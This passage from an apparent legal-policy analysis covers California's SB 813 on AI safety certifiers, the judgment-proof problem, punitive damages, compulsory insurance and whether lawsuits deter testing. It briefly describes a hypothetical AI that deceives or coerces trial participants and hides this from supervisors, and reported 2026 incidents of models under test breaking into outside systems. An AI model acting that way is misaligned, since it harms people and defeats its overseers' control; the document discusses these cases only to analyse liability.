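Staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee warned, in an analysis that CalMatters reproduces, that the presumption could encourage more lawsuits and make court proceedings more complex. They estimated the staff cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500. They did not explain why helping defendants would encourage people to sue, but a dispute over what a certificate proves could lengthen a trial. The committee held the bill on May 23, which stopped it for the rest of the year.

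### When the protection disappeared

McNerney removed the presumption on January 5, 2026, with amendments that deleted the whole section on lawsuits without replacing it. The amendments also renamed the certifiers "independent verification organizations" and moved the power to license them from the attorney general to a new state commission.

The date of the deletion is easy to get wrong because legislative staff kept reprinting the 2025 cost estimate, which still described the presumption. The estimate appears in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), written in January, although that document's summary of the bill mentions no legal protection. It appears again in an analysis from August 30, almost eight months after the deletion.

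| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in a lawsuit | Who could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Defeats injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | Developers, deployers and users |
| May 1, 2025 | Court presumes reasonable care unless it finds contrary evidence | Developers |
| January 5, 2026 | No special effect | Nobody in particular |
| July 2, 2026 | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Either side |
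| September 9, 2026 (enacted) | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Either side |

The Senate passed the January version 31–7. The trial lawyers and the consumer coalition were still listed as opponents that week, although the bill no longer contained the shield they had attacked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had joined them. TechNet now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives." The criticism was fair, since a developer who volunteered for certification would get no legal protection for doing so.

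### Building a supply of auditors

In June 2026, McNerney rewrote the bill again and linked it to AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill to register AI auditors. By then, California legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to make audits compulsory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several bills whose audit requirements were removed, including SB 53 and the chatbot bill, SB 243.

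The committee's staff found a possible explanation in a letter opposing AB 1405 from the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups. The groups wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. The staff concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who could conduct them and how. This explanation is a little generous to industry lobbyists, who have other reasons to oppose audits. But there is a shortage of qualified auditors, and it would hamper a mandate as well as a voluntary trade.

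SB 813 thus became a bill about creating auditors. Hadfield had hoped that legal protection would create demand for certifiers, but California decided to set their qualifications first and address demand later.

The June version would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of safety standards. The Chamber objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI. Assembly staff estimated that the work would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and California's technology department warned of overlap with SB 53. In August, legislators dropped the commission and gave a smaller job to the existing Government Operations Agency. The final votes on August 30 were 67–6 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate. Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, along with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence,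 transparency and integrity, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains neither a defense nor a presumption. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how certifiers can qualify and when they should lose their status. Developers do not have to hire a certifier, but certifiers must report their standards and methods to the agency and the legislature every year.

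The law deals with conflicts of interest more directly than the 2025 text did. A company may pay its certifier reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the company can't control the certifier's conclusions. A developer can still switch to a more lenient certifier the next year, but that matters less than it would have under the 2025 text, because a lenient certificate no longer takes away anyone's right to sue.

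### The new sides

Removing the shield changed who supported the bill. By July 2026, the trial lawyers and the consumer coalition no longer appeared on the Assembly committee's list of opponents. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, and Mothers Against Media Addiction supported the bill. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which also campaign for AI safety laws, said they would support it with amendments. TechNet and a regional business group remained opposed, and the Chamber said it would stay opposed unless the bill changed.

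By the final vote, the listed supporters were Fathom, Encode and Anthropic. Anthropic argued that ordinary audits check a company's internal controls, while the new certifiers would have the expertise to test the models themselves. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but called the California laws a step in the right direction. Two leading developers therefore welcomed outside assessment that gave them no legal protection. But supporting a voluntary law commits a developer to very little, so this doesn't show that either would submit to a strict certifier without some legal benefit.

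The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, was the only opponent listed at the end. One of its objections was that the law gives audits a role in lawsuits, which could turn a voluntary audit into something courts expect. This is possible, because a victim's lawyer could argue that a reasonable developer would have hired a certifier, even though the law says that failure to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. A developer that did hire one could use a good audit in its defense, and the court would decide how much weight to give it, which is very close to what the Consumer Attorneys had asked for in 2025.

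SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, but the first certifiers may not qualify until 2028. Their early customers may come from Illinois, where mandatory audits of large frontier developers begin on the same day as the California agency's deadline. Illinois does not require developers to use a California-approved certifier, but a developer that must hire an auditor anyway might well choose one.

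## Harms larger than a developer can pay for

The argument over SB 813 was mostly about injuries that a company could pay for, such as the death of a pedestrian. Lawmakers who want frontier models tested worry at least as much about harms that no company could pay for, such as an epidemic that terrorists start with a model's help. A court can order a bankrupt developer to pay a trillion dollars, but the victims will never receive it. A developer that knows this has less reason to prevent the harm and less reason to want protection from the lawsuit, so offering that protection is less likely to persuade it to test its models.

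*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how people behave when they are *judgment-proof*, meaning they cannot pay all the damages a court awards. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would lead to $100,000 in damages the same as one that would lead to $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Let *p* be the probability of an accident, *L* the harm it causes and *A* the injurer's assets. Society expects to lose *p* × *L*, but under strict liability the injurer expects to pay only *p* × min(*L*, *A*), where min(*L*, *A*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

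An injurer in this position spends too little on care and takes up activities that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the damage. Shavell imagines an electric company with $100 million in assets. Because it can lose no more than that, it may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then run the plant less safely than it should.

Shavell's model has accidents of only one size. A frontier developer might cause harms of very different sizes, so the threat of a lawsuit could deter some of them well and others hardly at all.

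### A test that immunity cannot buy

In a hypothetical example, a strictly liable developer has $100 billion in assets. Each year, its models have a 5% chance of causing a $2 billion harm, such as a cyberattack on a region's hospitals, and a 0.5% chance of causing a $2 trillion harm, such as an epidemic. The expected harm is $10.1 billion a year, with $0.1 billion from the smaller harm and $10 billion from the larger.

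The developer can pay for the cyberattack in full. If the epidemic happens, the developer loses only its $100 billion, so its expected cost from that danger is 0.005 × $100 billion, or $0.5 billion a year. In total, it expects to pay $0.6 billion a year, about 6% of the harm it expects to cause.

Now suppose $1 billion of testing a year would halve the chance of the epidemic. The testing would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, five times its cost. But it would save the developer only $0.25 billion in expected damages, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it.

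A legislature might then offer a shield in return for the test. Even immunity from every claim would be worth only $0.6 billion a year to this developer, because that is all it expects to pay, given that it could not pay for the full harm. It would have to spend $1 billion to save $0.6 billion, so it would turn the offer down. A weaker shield would be worth less, and one that stopped at $500 million in damage, like a version of Ball's, might be worth nothing against these two dangers.

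The result changes with the developer's assets:

| Developer's assets | What it expects to pay each year without the test | What the test saves it in damages | What it does about a $1 billion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.25 billion | Refuses it, even for total immunity |
| $300 billion | $1.6 billion | $0.75 billion | Runs it only in exchange for immunity |
| $1 trillion | $5.1 billion | $2.5 billion | Runs it without any offer |

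With these numbers, the shield produces extra testing only if the developer has between $180 billion and $400 billion. A developer with less would decline the trade, and one with more would test even without the shield, so the legislature would give up victims' claims without getting any extra testing. The earlier example had a similar middle range. Lawsuits were too weak a threat there because victims won only some of the cases they should have won, and they are too weak here because the developer can't pay for all the harm.

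A supporter of the trade could object that the example leaves out ordinary lawsuits. A large developer faces many smaller claims, and immunity would also save it those damages and the legal fees. If these came to more than $0.4 billion a year, which is possible for a company with hundreds of millions of users, the $100 billion developer would accept the immunity and run the test. But the legislature would then be taking away the claims of people like the hospital patient in exchange for a test meant to prevent epidemics, and lawsuits work best for claims like that patient's.

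### Where negligence does better

Strict liability can produce less care than a negligence rule when a developer can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose the test costs $0.4 billion instead of $1 billion. Under strict liability, the developer with $100 billion still skips it, because the test lowers its expected loss by only $0.25 billion. Under a negligence rule, if courts treat the test as part of reasonable care, a developer that runs it owes nothing even if the epidemic happens anyway. Testing then removes the developer's entire expected loss of $0.5 billion, so it is worth the $0.4 billion.

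Shavell proved a general version of this. Under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and it takes more care as its assets grow. Under negligence, the injurer switches to the proper level of care once its assets pass a certain threshold, which is lower than the harm it could cause.

Negligence law works here much like a conditional shield. A developer that takes the required precaution escapes liability, which is the same reward Ball's plan offers for a certificate. If courts never made mistakes, adding a shield would change nothing. A shield is useful only because courts might wrongly hold a careful developer liable. In this example, the developer would run the $0.4 billion test even without a shield, unless it put the chance of that mistake above 40%.

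Negligence has its own limit, though, as an example from Ramakrishnan shows. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three sets of safeguards:

| Safeguards | Cost | Remaining risk of catastrophe | Expected damages if the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million |
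| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would stop at the basic safeguards because its total cost would be lowest there, at $60 million. If a negligence court accepted the advanced safeguards as reasonable care, the developer would buy them for $50 million and owe nothing. Ramakrishnan's own figures suggest that negligence would not lead the developer to choose the comprehensive safeguards, although he thinks it provides a significant incentive to do so. They would be by far the best for the public, but they cost $200 million, twice what the developer expects to lose if it takes no precautions at all. If a court insisted on them, the developer would still buy only the basic ones.

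The advantage of negligence also depends on how courts treat causation. In the main example, testing would prevent only half of the epidemics. If a developer that skipped the test had to pay only for that half, it would expect to pay $0.25 billion for skipping it, and negligence would do no better than strict liability. Weil has argued that victims of AI will find it hard to prove that the missing test made the difference. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In a 1998 case, a federal appeals court ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, this is enough to support a finding that the negligence caused the harm. Negligence would keep its advantage over strict liability only if courts were similarly generous to plaintiffs in AI cases.

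Economists don't all agree that negligence does better than strict liability. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan extend Shavell's model to more realistic cases and find that negligence can lead to less care.

Weil also argues for strict liability because, in his view, courts applying negligence law consider only which precautions a developer should have added, not whether it should have released the model at all. Negligence law therefore cannot cover harm that current science can neither predict nor prevent. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks a developer that told a jury nobody could have made its model safe would invite punitive damages, and he is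 probably right about how juries would react. For the largest harms, however, the disagreement matters less, because a developer that loses under either rule can pay no more than it has.

### What developers could lose in 2026

The largest developers are now worth far more than $100 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) used valuations of about $60 billion for Anthropic and $300 billion for OpenAI, and judged that a sudden $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt many AI start-ups and might bankrupt even those two. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It raised $81 billion and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). OpenAI was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion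 the same month (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

Victims could not collect anything close to these sums. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, and a company that had helped cause an epidemic would probably never earn them. Much of a young AI company's value lies in its algorithms, reputation and staff, which a court can't hand over to victims. A court could more easily reach the $81 billion, provided Anthropic hasn't spent it.

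Deterrence, though, depends on how much the owners stand to lose, and a catastrophe could cost them nearly all of the $1.5 trillion. With that much at stake, the $1 billion test would save them $3.75 billion a year in expected losses, so they would want it even without a shield. This is true even if most of the loss came from customers leaving rather than from lawsuits, because a shield would not cover that part of the loss and the owners would have good reason to avoid it whatever the law said.

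So the judgment-proof problem is less serious for the leading developers than it was when most of this scholarship appeared, but it still arises when the harm exceeds what even they can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer choosing between a release with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. If the developer has less than $1 trillion, strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. If it has $1.5 trillion, it has some reason but not enough, because the riskier release would raise its owners' expected loss by only $5 billion while raising the expected harm to everyone by $40 billion.

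The problem remains serious for smaller developers, which may reach the same capabilities a year or two later at a fraction of the cost. Today's valuations could also fall quickly, and a market crash might leave a developer unable to pay damages even if its models had not changed.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* questions whether assets explain developers' behavior at all. Shavell's model leaves out future profits and everything people want besides money. The author expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, and considers the race for market share a more important cause of carelessness. If the author is right, larger damages would achieve less than Weil hopes, a shield would achieve less than Ball hopes, and companies that hardly think about lawsuits would have to be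 ordered to test.

### Punishing the near miss

Legal scholars debated how to handle very large harms in the online magazine Lawfare in 2024. In May, van der Merwe and colleagues gave the judgment-proof problem as one reason not to rely on tort law alone. They added that judges sometimes limit liability for large disasters because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. They also worried that the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and that the threat of damages will not deter a company that does not expect an accident. They concluded that regulators should require certain precautions of every developer, whatever the developer thinks of its own risks.

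Weil replied in August that the law could solve the first problem by collecting the money earlier, before a catastrophe ruins the developer and makes a judgment unenforceable. If a smaller accident reveals that the developer had risked a catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for that risk to the compensation for the accident itself.

Weil gives the example of a company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. The system struggles to recruit volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug badly injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that gives each $20 million in punitive damages, in addition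 to the $100,000.

The award in the example is probably too small. The company pays the $2 billion only if the trial goes wrong in a way that exposes the system, and the participants sue and win. If the chance of all that is one in ten, the company's expected payment is only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match the risk.

A larger award may again be more than the developer can pay. Suppose that the $2 billion cyberattack would expose the same flaw that could lead to the epidemic, and that the developer again has $100 billion. The epidemic accounts for $10 billion of expected harm a year, of which the developer expects to pay $0.5 billion. If such a cyberattack happens about once in 20 years, a court would have to award $190 billion to charge the developer the missing $9.5 billion a year, which is more than it has. If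 such attacks happened about once in five years, $47.5 billion would be enough, and the developer could pay. Weil's proposal therefore needs accidents that reveal the larger risk, happen fairly often and lead to awards the developer can pay. He concedes that it works badly if such warnings are unlikely, and that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent a catastrophe, though he sees no strong reason to expect either problem.

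Punitive damages may also be unavailable for the near misses of 2026, in which models under test entered outside companies' systems. These incidents revealed poor containment but did little damage, and Weil wants courts to punish exactly this kind of event. However, courts can award punitive damages only on top of a successful claim, and there may not be one. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without destroying anything, forcing the company to spend a great deal on investigation and protection. Tort law currently offers that company no remedy. He suggests that courts create one by borrowing from the federal computer crime statute, and Weil's plan would need a change of this kind.

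Two older doctrines also limit punitive damages. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and due process concerns make courts reluctant to award large multiples of the actual harm. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the harm. He points out that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. A legislature could not remove a constitutional limit, however, so the size of the award might be the harder problem.

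A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. If it settled on 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the $2 billion award would fall to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least has a real accident to learn from, whereas a regulator must guess beforehand. This is a good point, but the regulator's question is often easier. To justify the $1 billion test in the main example, a regulator only needs to be confident that the yearly chance of an epidemic is above 0.1%. The test is justified whether the true figure is 0.3% or 3%. A jury has to choose a specific number, so any mistake changes the award in proportion.

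### Making developers insure

Weil proposes compulsory insurance as a check on overconfident developers. A legislature would require more coverage as a model's dangerous capabilities grew. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or persuade investors to put up enough money to cover the risk, couldn't release the model. In effect, the insurer would decide whether a model could be released, and it would presumably be more cautious than the developer because its own money would be at stake. Weil admits that this is partly regulation.

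A legislature would have to make the insurance compulsory because judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium covers damage the injurer would never have had to pay for. Shavell also shows that compulsory insurance leads companies to take the right level of care if insurers can observe how careful they are and charge careless ones more. If insurers can't observe this, a fully insured company has no reason to take any care, and the requirement makes things worse. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reaches the same conclusion and warns that such requirements can also keep companies with few assets out of useful activities.

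Insurers therefore need some way to measure how dangerous a model is, and they would lack testing standards just as certifiers and regulators do. But they have a better motive to get the measurement right than the certifiers in Ball's plan, because an insurer that approves a dangerous model has to pay for the damage, while a certifier risks its license.

But the insurer pays only up to a limit, and the limit for catastrophes is low. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that even a company with several policies can't buy more than about $20 billion of coverage in total. Adding that amount to the $100 billion developer's assets would raise the $1 billion test's value to the developer from $0.25 billion to only $0.3 billion. For a start-up with $5 billion, the same coverage would raise the money at stake from $5 billion to $25 billion. Compulsory insurance therefore works much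 better for small developers than for the largest ones, and the paper reaches a similar conclusion.

Two proposals could raise the limit. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, which a regulator could require frontier developers to issue. Investors put up money in advance and earn regular payments from the developer, but they can lose the money if a defined disaster happens. The bonds would bring in new funds, but fully covering a $2 trillion harm would tie up $2 trillion of investors' money, more than the market value of Anthropic. Under another proposal, the government would insure the largest risks itself and charge developers a premium based on how dangerous their models are. The developer in the example would owe a full premium of $10 billion a year for the epidemic. The $1 billion test would cut that to $5 billion, so the developer would gladly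 pay for it. Government insurance would have no ceiling on coverage, but an agency would have to estimate the risk, and developers would lobby hard over the result.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw on experience with cybersecurity to explain why they doubt that liability and insurance can be the main way to make AI safe. The comparison is a good one because cyber insurers also cover a risk that changes quickly and depends on how well clients defend themselves against intelligent attackers. In the 2010s, several traditional insurers discovered that their ordinary policies exposed them to cyber losses. Critics of regulation by insurance, including Schwarcz, have also collected cases from other fields in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to complete checklists and hide information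 instead of becoming safer. A developer's insurer could do the same, especially if several insurers competed for about five large clients.

Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. This suggests that insurers do not yet think they can price the risk, but these are mostly policies for businesses that use AI, so a frontier developer might still find an insurer. A reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI is more hopeful. It describes start-ups that are competing to help insurers price the risk, including one that employs the reply's author.

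If insurers would not cover powerful models, Weil's requirement would ban their release by all developers except those rich enough to insure themselves. He might accept that for a dangerous model. But the richest developers could then release a model that a smaller and more careful rival could not, which would be a strange result.

Compulsory insurance also works badly alongside a liability shield. Weil and Arnold point out that insurance probably won't work without liability, because an insurer that will never have to pay a claim has no risk to price. If a legislature gave certified developers immunity, it would remove the insurer's reason to check them. Weil objects for a related reason to the Price-Anderson Act, which paired the 1957 cap on nuclear liability with compulsory insurance. He argues that such a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but he wants developers or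 their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes so that they will work to prevent those outcomes.

### A developer with little left to lose

Large damages can also make a developer more reckless. Suppose a developer has already caused a disaster and expects the courts to bankrupt it in a few years. Ramakrishnan argues that it then has a reason to "gamble for resurrection," or take a big risk in the hope of earning enough to survive the judgment. If the gamble fails and hurts more people, the owners are no worse off, because they were going to lose the company anyway.

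A hypothetical developer has $100 billion and expects to owe $150 billion. It could rush out a new model with a 30% chance of earning $100 billion and a 70% chance of earning nothing and causing $50 billion of new harm. On average, the release would cause $5 billion more harm than it earns. If the developer waits, its owners end up with nothing. If it releases the model and succeeds, it has $200 billion, pays the $150 billion it owes, and keeps $50 billion. A 30% chance of $50 billion is worth $15 billion to the owners, even though the release makes society poorer on average.

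Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence standard reduces this danger somewhat, because a developer that might still win its case has more to lose and knows that new recklessness could turn the jury against it. The problem gets worse under Weil's proposal, which calls for very large punitive damages. The $47.5 billion award in the earlier example would take almost half of the developer's assets, and a second one would nearly ruin it.

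A shield would help here, because a developer protected from the lawsuit has no judgment to escape, but it would do so by removing the liability that gave the developer a reason to avoid the first disaster. A regulator that could suspend the developer's releases while the case was pending would stop the gamble and leave that liability in place.

### Acting before the harm

Shavell considers several other remedies. A legislature could restrict a dangerous activity to companies with enough assets, but a requirement of $2 trillion would exclude every developer whose value appears above. Courts could extend liability to others who control the injurer and have money of their own, which might include the large technology companies that finance some developers. Ramakrishnan cites a complaint against OpenAI alleging that Microsoft approved the release of a model through a joint safety board. Executives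 who don't fear for the company's money might fear for their own, or fear prison. Ramakrishnan suggests making officers and directors personally liable for a catastrophe if the developer had failed to hire competent outside investigators. No executive could pay for a catastrophe, but the threat of personal ruin might persuade executives to hire the investigators.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change to liability law would be enough. He concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must give independent parties the power to check that they do, partly because fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from looking for dangers. In September 2024, he had argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation "may be premature." He wrote then that highly dangerous capabilities had not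 yet emerged, but in 2026 he says that they are emerging. Weil still wants to rely mainly on liability, though he accepts direct rules for some gaps, such as government help in protecting models from theft by foreign states.

A testing mandate has an advantage over all forms of liability because it penalizes skipping the test. An inspector can therefore impose the penalty before any catastrophe, while the developer can still pay. The developer with $100 billion would run the $1 billion test if it expected a fine of more than $0.75 billion for skipping it, since the test also saves it $0.25 billion in damages. If inspectors caught half of all violations, a fine of just over $1.5 billion would be enough. That is only 1.5% of the developer's assets, but 500 times the largest fine under the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. With fines as small as those, a mandate would do little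 better than a lawsuit at getting a company that cared only about money to run the test.

A mandate also works only as well as the test the regulator chooses. If the agency orders a $1 billion test that finds nothing, the public is no safer. And as Shavell points out, a company that obeys a safety rule still doesn't pay for the harm that remains. After the test, the developer in the example would still impose about $5.1 billion of expected harm a year and expect to pay $0.35 billion of it. It might release a model that earned it $1 billion a year, even though the model would cost everyone else about five times as much. A regulator could prevent that with the power to block the release, but not with a fine for skipping tests. The three proposals in Congress would create that power, while the state laws do not.

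## Whether fear of lawsuits keeps developers from looking for dangers

Testing can also raise the damages a developer expects to pay, though in the examples so far it could only lower them. Suppose a developer tests its model, finds that it can write software for attacking hospitals, and releases it with safeguards that later fail. If a patient is harmed in an attack that used the model, the patient's lawyers can use the test report as evidence that the developer knew of the danger, and perhaps also that the model was capable of the attack. A developer that never ran the test has no such report. Lawyers who worry about this may advise developers to test less, write less down or keep the results private.

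Ramakrishnan considers this disincentive to test a serious weakness of tort law for governing AI. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, and the risk of lawsuits adds another. A careful company can point to its tests as proof of reasonable care, but the same records can help a victim prove causation, and knowledge of a risk can expose the company to punitive damages. The problem is familiar from litigation over toxic chemicals, but chemical companies and carmakers also answer to federal agencies that can order tests or recalls. Frontier developers face nothing comparable in the United States, and even California's SB 53 doesn't specify what they must test.

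The public also relies on AI developers' own research to an unusual degree. Anyone can count car crashes, but few people outside the frontier labs have the expertise and access to find out, before an attack, whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Would strict liability help?

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would, at most, partly remove the legal incentive not to look for dangers. A developer would have to pay whether or not it was careless, so proof of what it knew should matter less. But evidence that it knew of a danger would still expose it to punitive damages, and would probably lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but compensation alone often gives companies too little reason to be careful.

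Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the developer, because causation is most of what the victim must prove. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can log what customers do, and those logs may show that an attacker used the model. Once the weights are public, an attacker can run the model privately, and victims may never learn which model the attacker used.

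Suppose an attack would do $1 billion of damage. If the developer keeps the model on its servers, the chance of an attack is 1%, and victims could trace 80% of attacks to the model. If it publishes the weights, the chance rises to 3%, but victims could trace only 10%. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $8 million if it keeps the model on its servers and $3 million if it publishes the weights, so publishing saves it $5 million even though it triples the chance of an attack.

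Under negligence, a developer that kept the model on its servers and took reasonable care would owe nothing, so publishing the model would cost it $3 million in expected damages. But this assumes courts would call publication careless. If, as Weil's account suggests, they would not question the decision to publish, negligence would do little to discourage publication either. Ramakrishnan seems right to conclude more broadly that each rule is worse in one respect, and that any rule that makes developers compensate victims will give them some reason not to look for harm.

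### How lawsuits bring facts out

Lawsuits also uncover information companies would rather keep private. In American courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. The complaint in the Raine case alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and overruled staff who wanted more time to test. Several later complaints make similar allegations. OpenAI says its testing was thorough, and discovery should help settle which account is correct.

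Ramakrishnan cites Conor Dwyer Reynolds's 2016 study of car recalls, which found that private litigators had played a direct part in starting recalls by investigating defects. Some scholars prefer negligence-like rules because they require more of this investigation. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness must find out what the company did, whereas under strict liability the plaintiff can win without that information.

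Ramakrishnan accepts part of this argument but would still spare some victims from having to investigate. If a model does something plainly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness from that alone. He thinks it would be unfair to make people with strong claims pay for investigations that benefit everyone else. He expects plaintiffs to keep investigating anyway, because proof of bad conduct brings larger awards.

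Fear of lawsuits can also be a reason to test. In its answer to the Raine complaint, OpenAI told the court that GPT-4o had passed state-of-the-art tests, including on users' mental health, and pointed to its published safety scorecard. Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behavior, and found none. The developers all said that they had taken reasonable precautions, which a company without test results would have trouble claiming.

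*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that keeping good safety records saves responsible developers money. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough records of how a company manages risk can greatly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get.

These arguments work best for tests that other developers already run. A developer that skips a standard test looks careless, and one that passes can show the result to a jury. But if a company doesn't look for a danger that nobody has tested for, a victim will struggle to show that reasonable care required the test, and if the company runs the test and finds the danger, it has created evidence against itself. So lawsuits probably encourage routine testing but discourage more exploratory testing, which is especially valuable when the technology is new.

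Courts could also make it easier to prove that a missing test would have made a difference. In cases about missing warnings, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a proper warning. They could likewise presume that a developer would have acted on the result of a test it should have run. Developers would then have less reason to avoid testing, but only for tests that a court considered part of reasonable care.

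### What happened in cybersecurity

The best evidence on how companies respond to this fear comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022, mainly with lawyers, insurers and the investigators who work out how hackers got into a company's network. Companies often put a lawyer in charge of these investigations because communications with lawyers, and documents prepared for a lawsuit, can be exempt from discovery. But two court rulings in 2020 made lawyers doubt that this exemption would protect investigators' reports.

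Many lawyers responded by making sure there was no report. None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write one, and about half usually told them not to. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of investigations produced a written report before the rulings and at least 75% did not afterward. An investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to list all the client's mistakes.

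Many of the lawyers thought a spoken briefing was enough, but the investigators mostly disagreed. One said he was not going to read 7,000 internet addresses aloud to a client that needed to block them. Without a written report, security staff also had no document to show their managers when they asked for money to fix the problem. And because companies were more willing to write up incidents they had handled well, they were least likely to keep a record of the ones they could learn most from.

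The study found a much weaker effect on testing before a breach. Some lawyers softened alarming assessments, and one told the testers to leave a terrible report as a draft. But most interviewees thought companies would hardly ever skip such tests for fear of lawsuits, because protection from hackers far outweighed the legal risk.

For AI, this suggests that developers will keep testing their models but may be reluctant to write frankly about what went wrong after an incident. The first prediction may be too optimistic, because a company that tests its own network protects itself, while a developer that tests whether its model could help someone make biological weapons mainly protects other people and so has less reason to accept the legal risk. Schwarcz and colleagues also didn't interview companies' in-house lawyers, who would presumably have a say in whether to order a test. Interviews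 can show what lawyers advised, but not how many later breaches a written report would have prevented.

Several developers disclosed breaches committed by models under test in the summer of 2026, even though the disclosures could help a plaintiff. This gives some reason for optimism about disclosure, since it suggests that fear of lawsuits doesn't control what developers say. But the affected companies might have discovered the intrusions anyway, and outsiders can't compare what developers published with what they chose not to write down.

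### Three remedies for one problem

If developers avoid tests because the results could hurt them in court, a legislature can protect those that test, require all of them to test, or make lawsuits more expensive for those that do not. People who agree that fear of lawsuits seriously discourages testing can therefore disagree about whether to offer legal protection.

Ball's plan is an example of protection. Kierans and colleagues suggest something similar, with a federal body certifying safety practices and a cap on liability encouraging developers to adopt them, as in the nuclear industry. Ramakrishnan is more interested in raising the price of ignorance. He thinks legislatures might consider penalties or extra damages, beyond compensation, when a victim successfully sues a developer that:

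- failed to discover and disclose the harm, or to take reasonable steps to do so;
- failed to hire competent, independent outsiders to look periodically for risks of that kind; or
- caused a catastrophe after failing to use a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that might well have prevented it.

The personal liability he suggests for officers and directors after a catastrophe could also apply if the company had not taken the rival's precaution. This comparison would give each developer a strong reason to find out what its rivals test for. It might also discourage them all from setting an expensive new standard.

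A hypothetical case shows how the remedies differ. A developer's biologists think there is a 50% chance that its new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. If they are right, releasing it without special safeguards would carry a 2% chance of an outbreak that costs $10 billion. Testing the model, and adding safeguards if it proves dangerous, would cost $5 million on average and halve the risk. The expected harm would fall from $100 million to $50 million, so the public should want the test.

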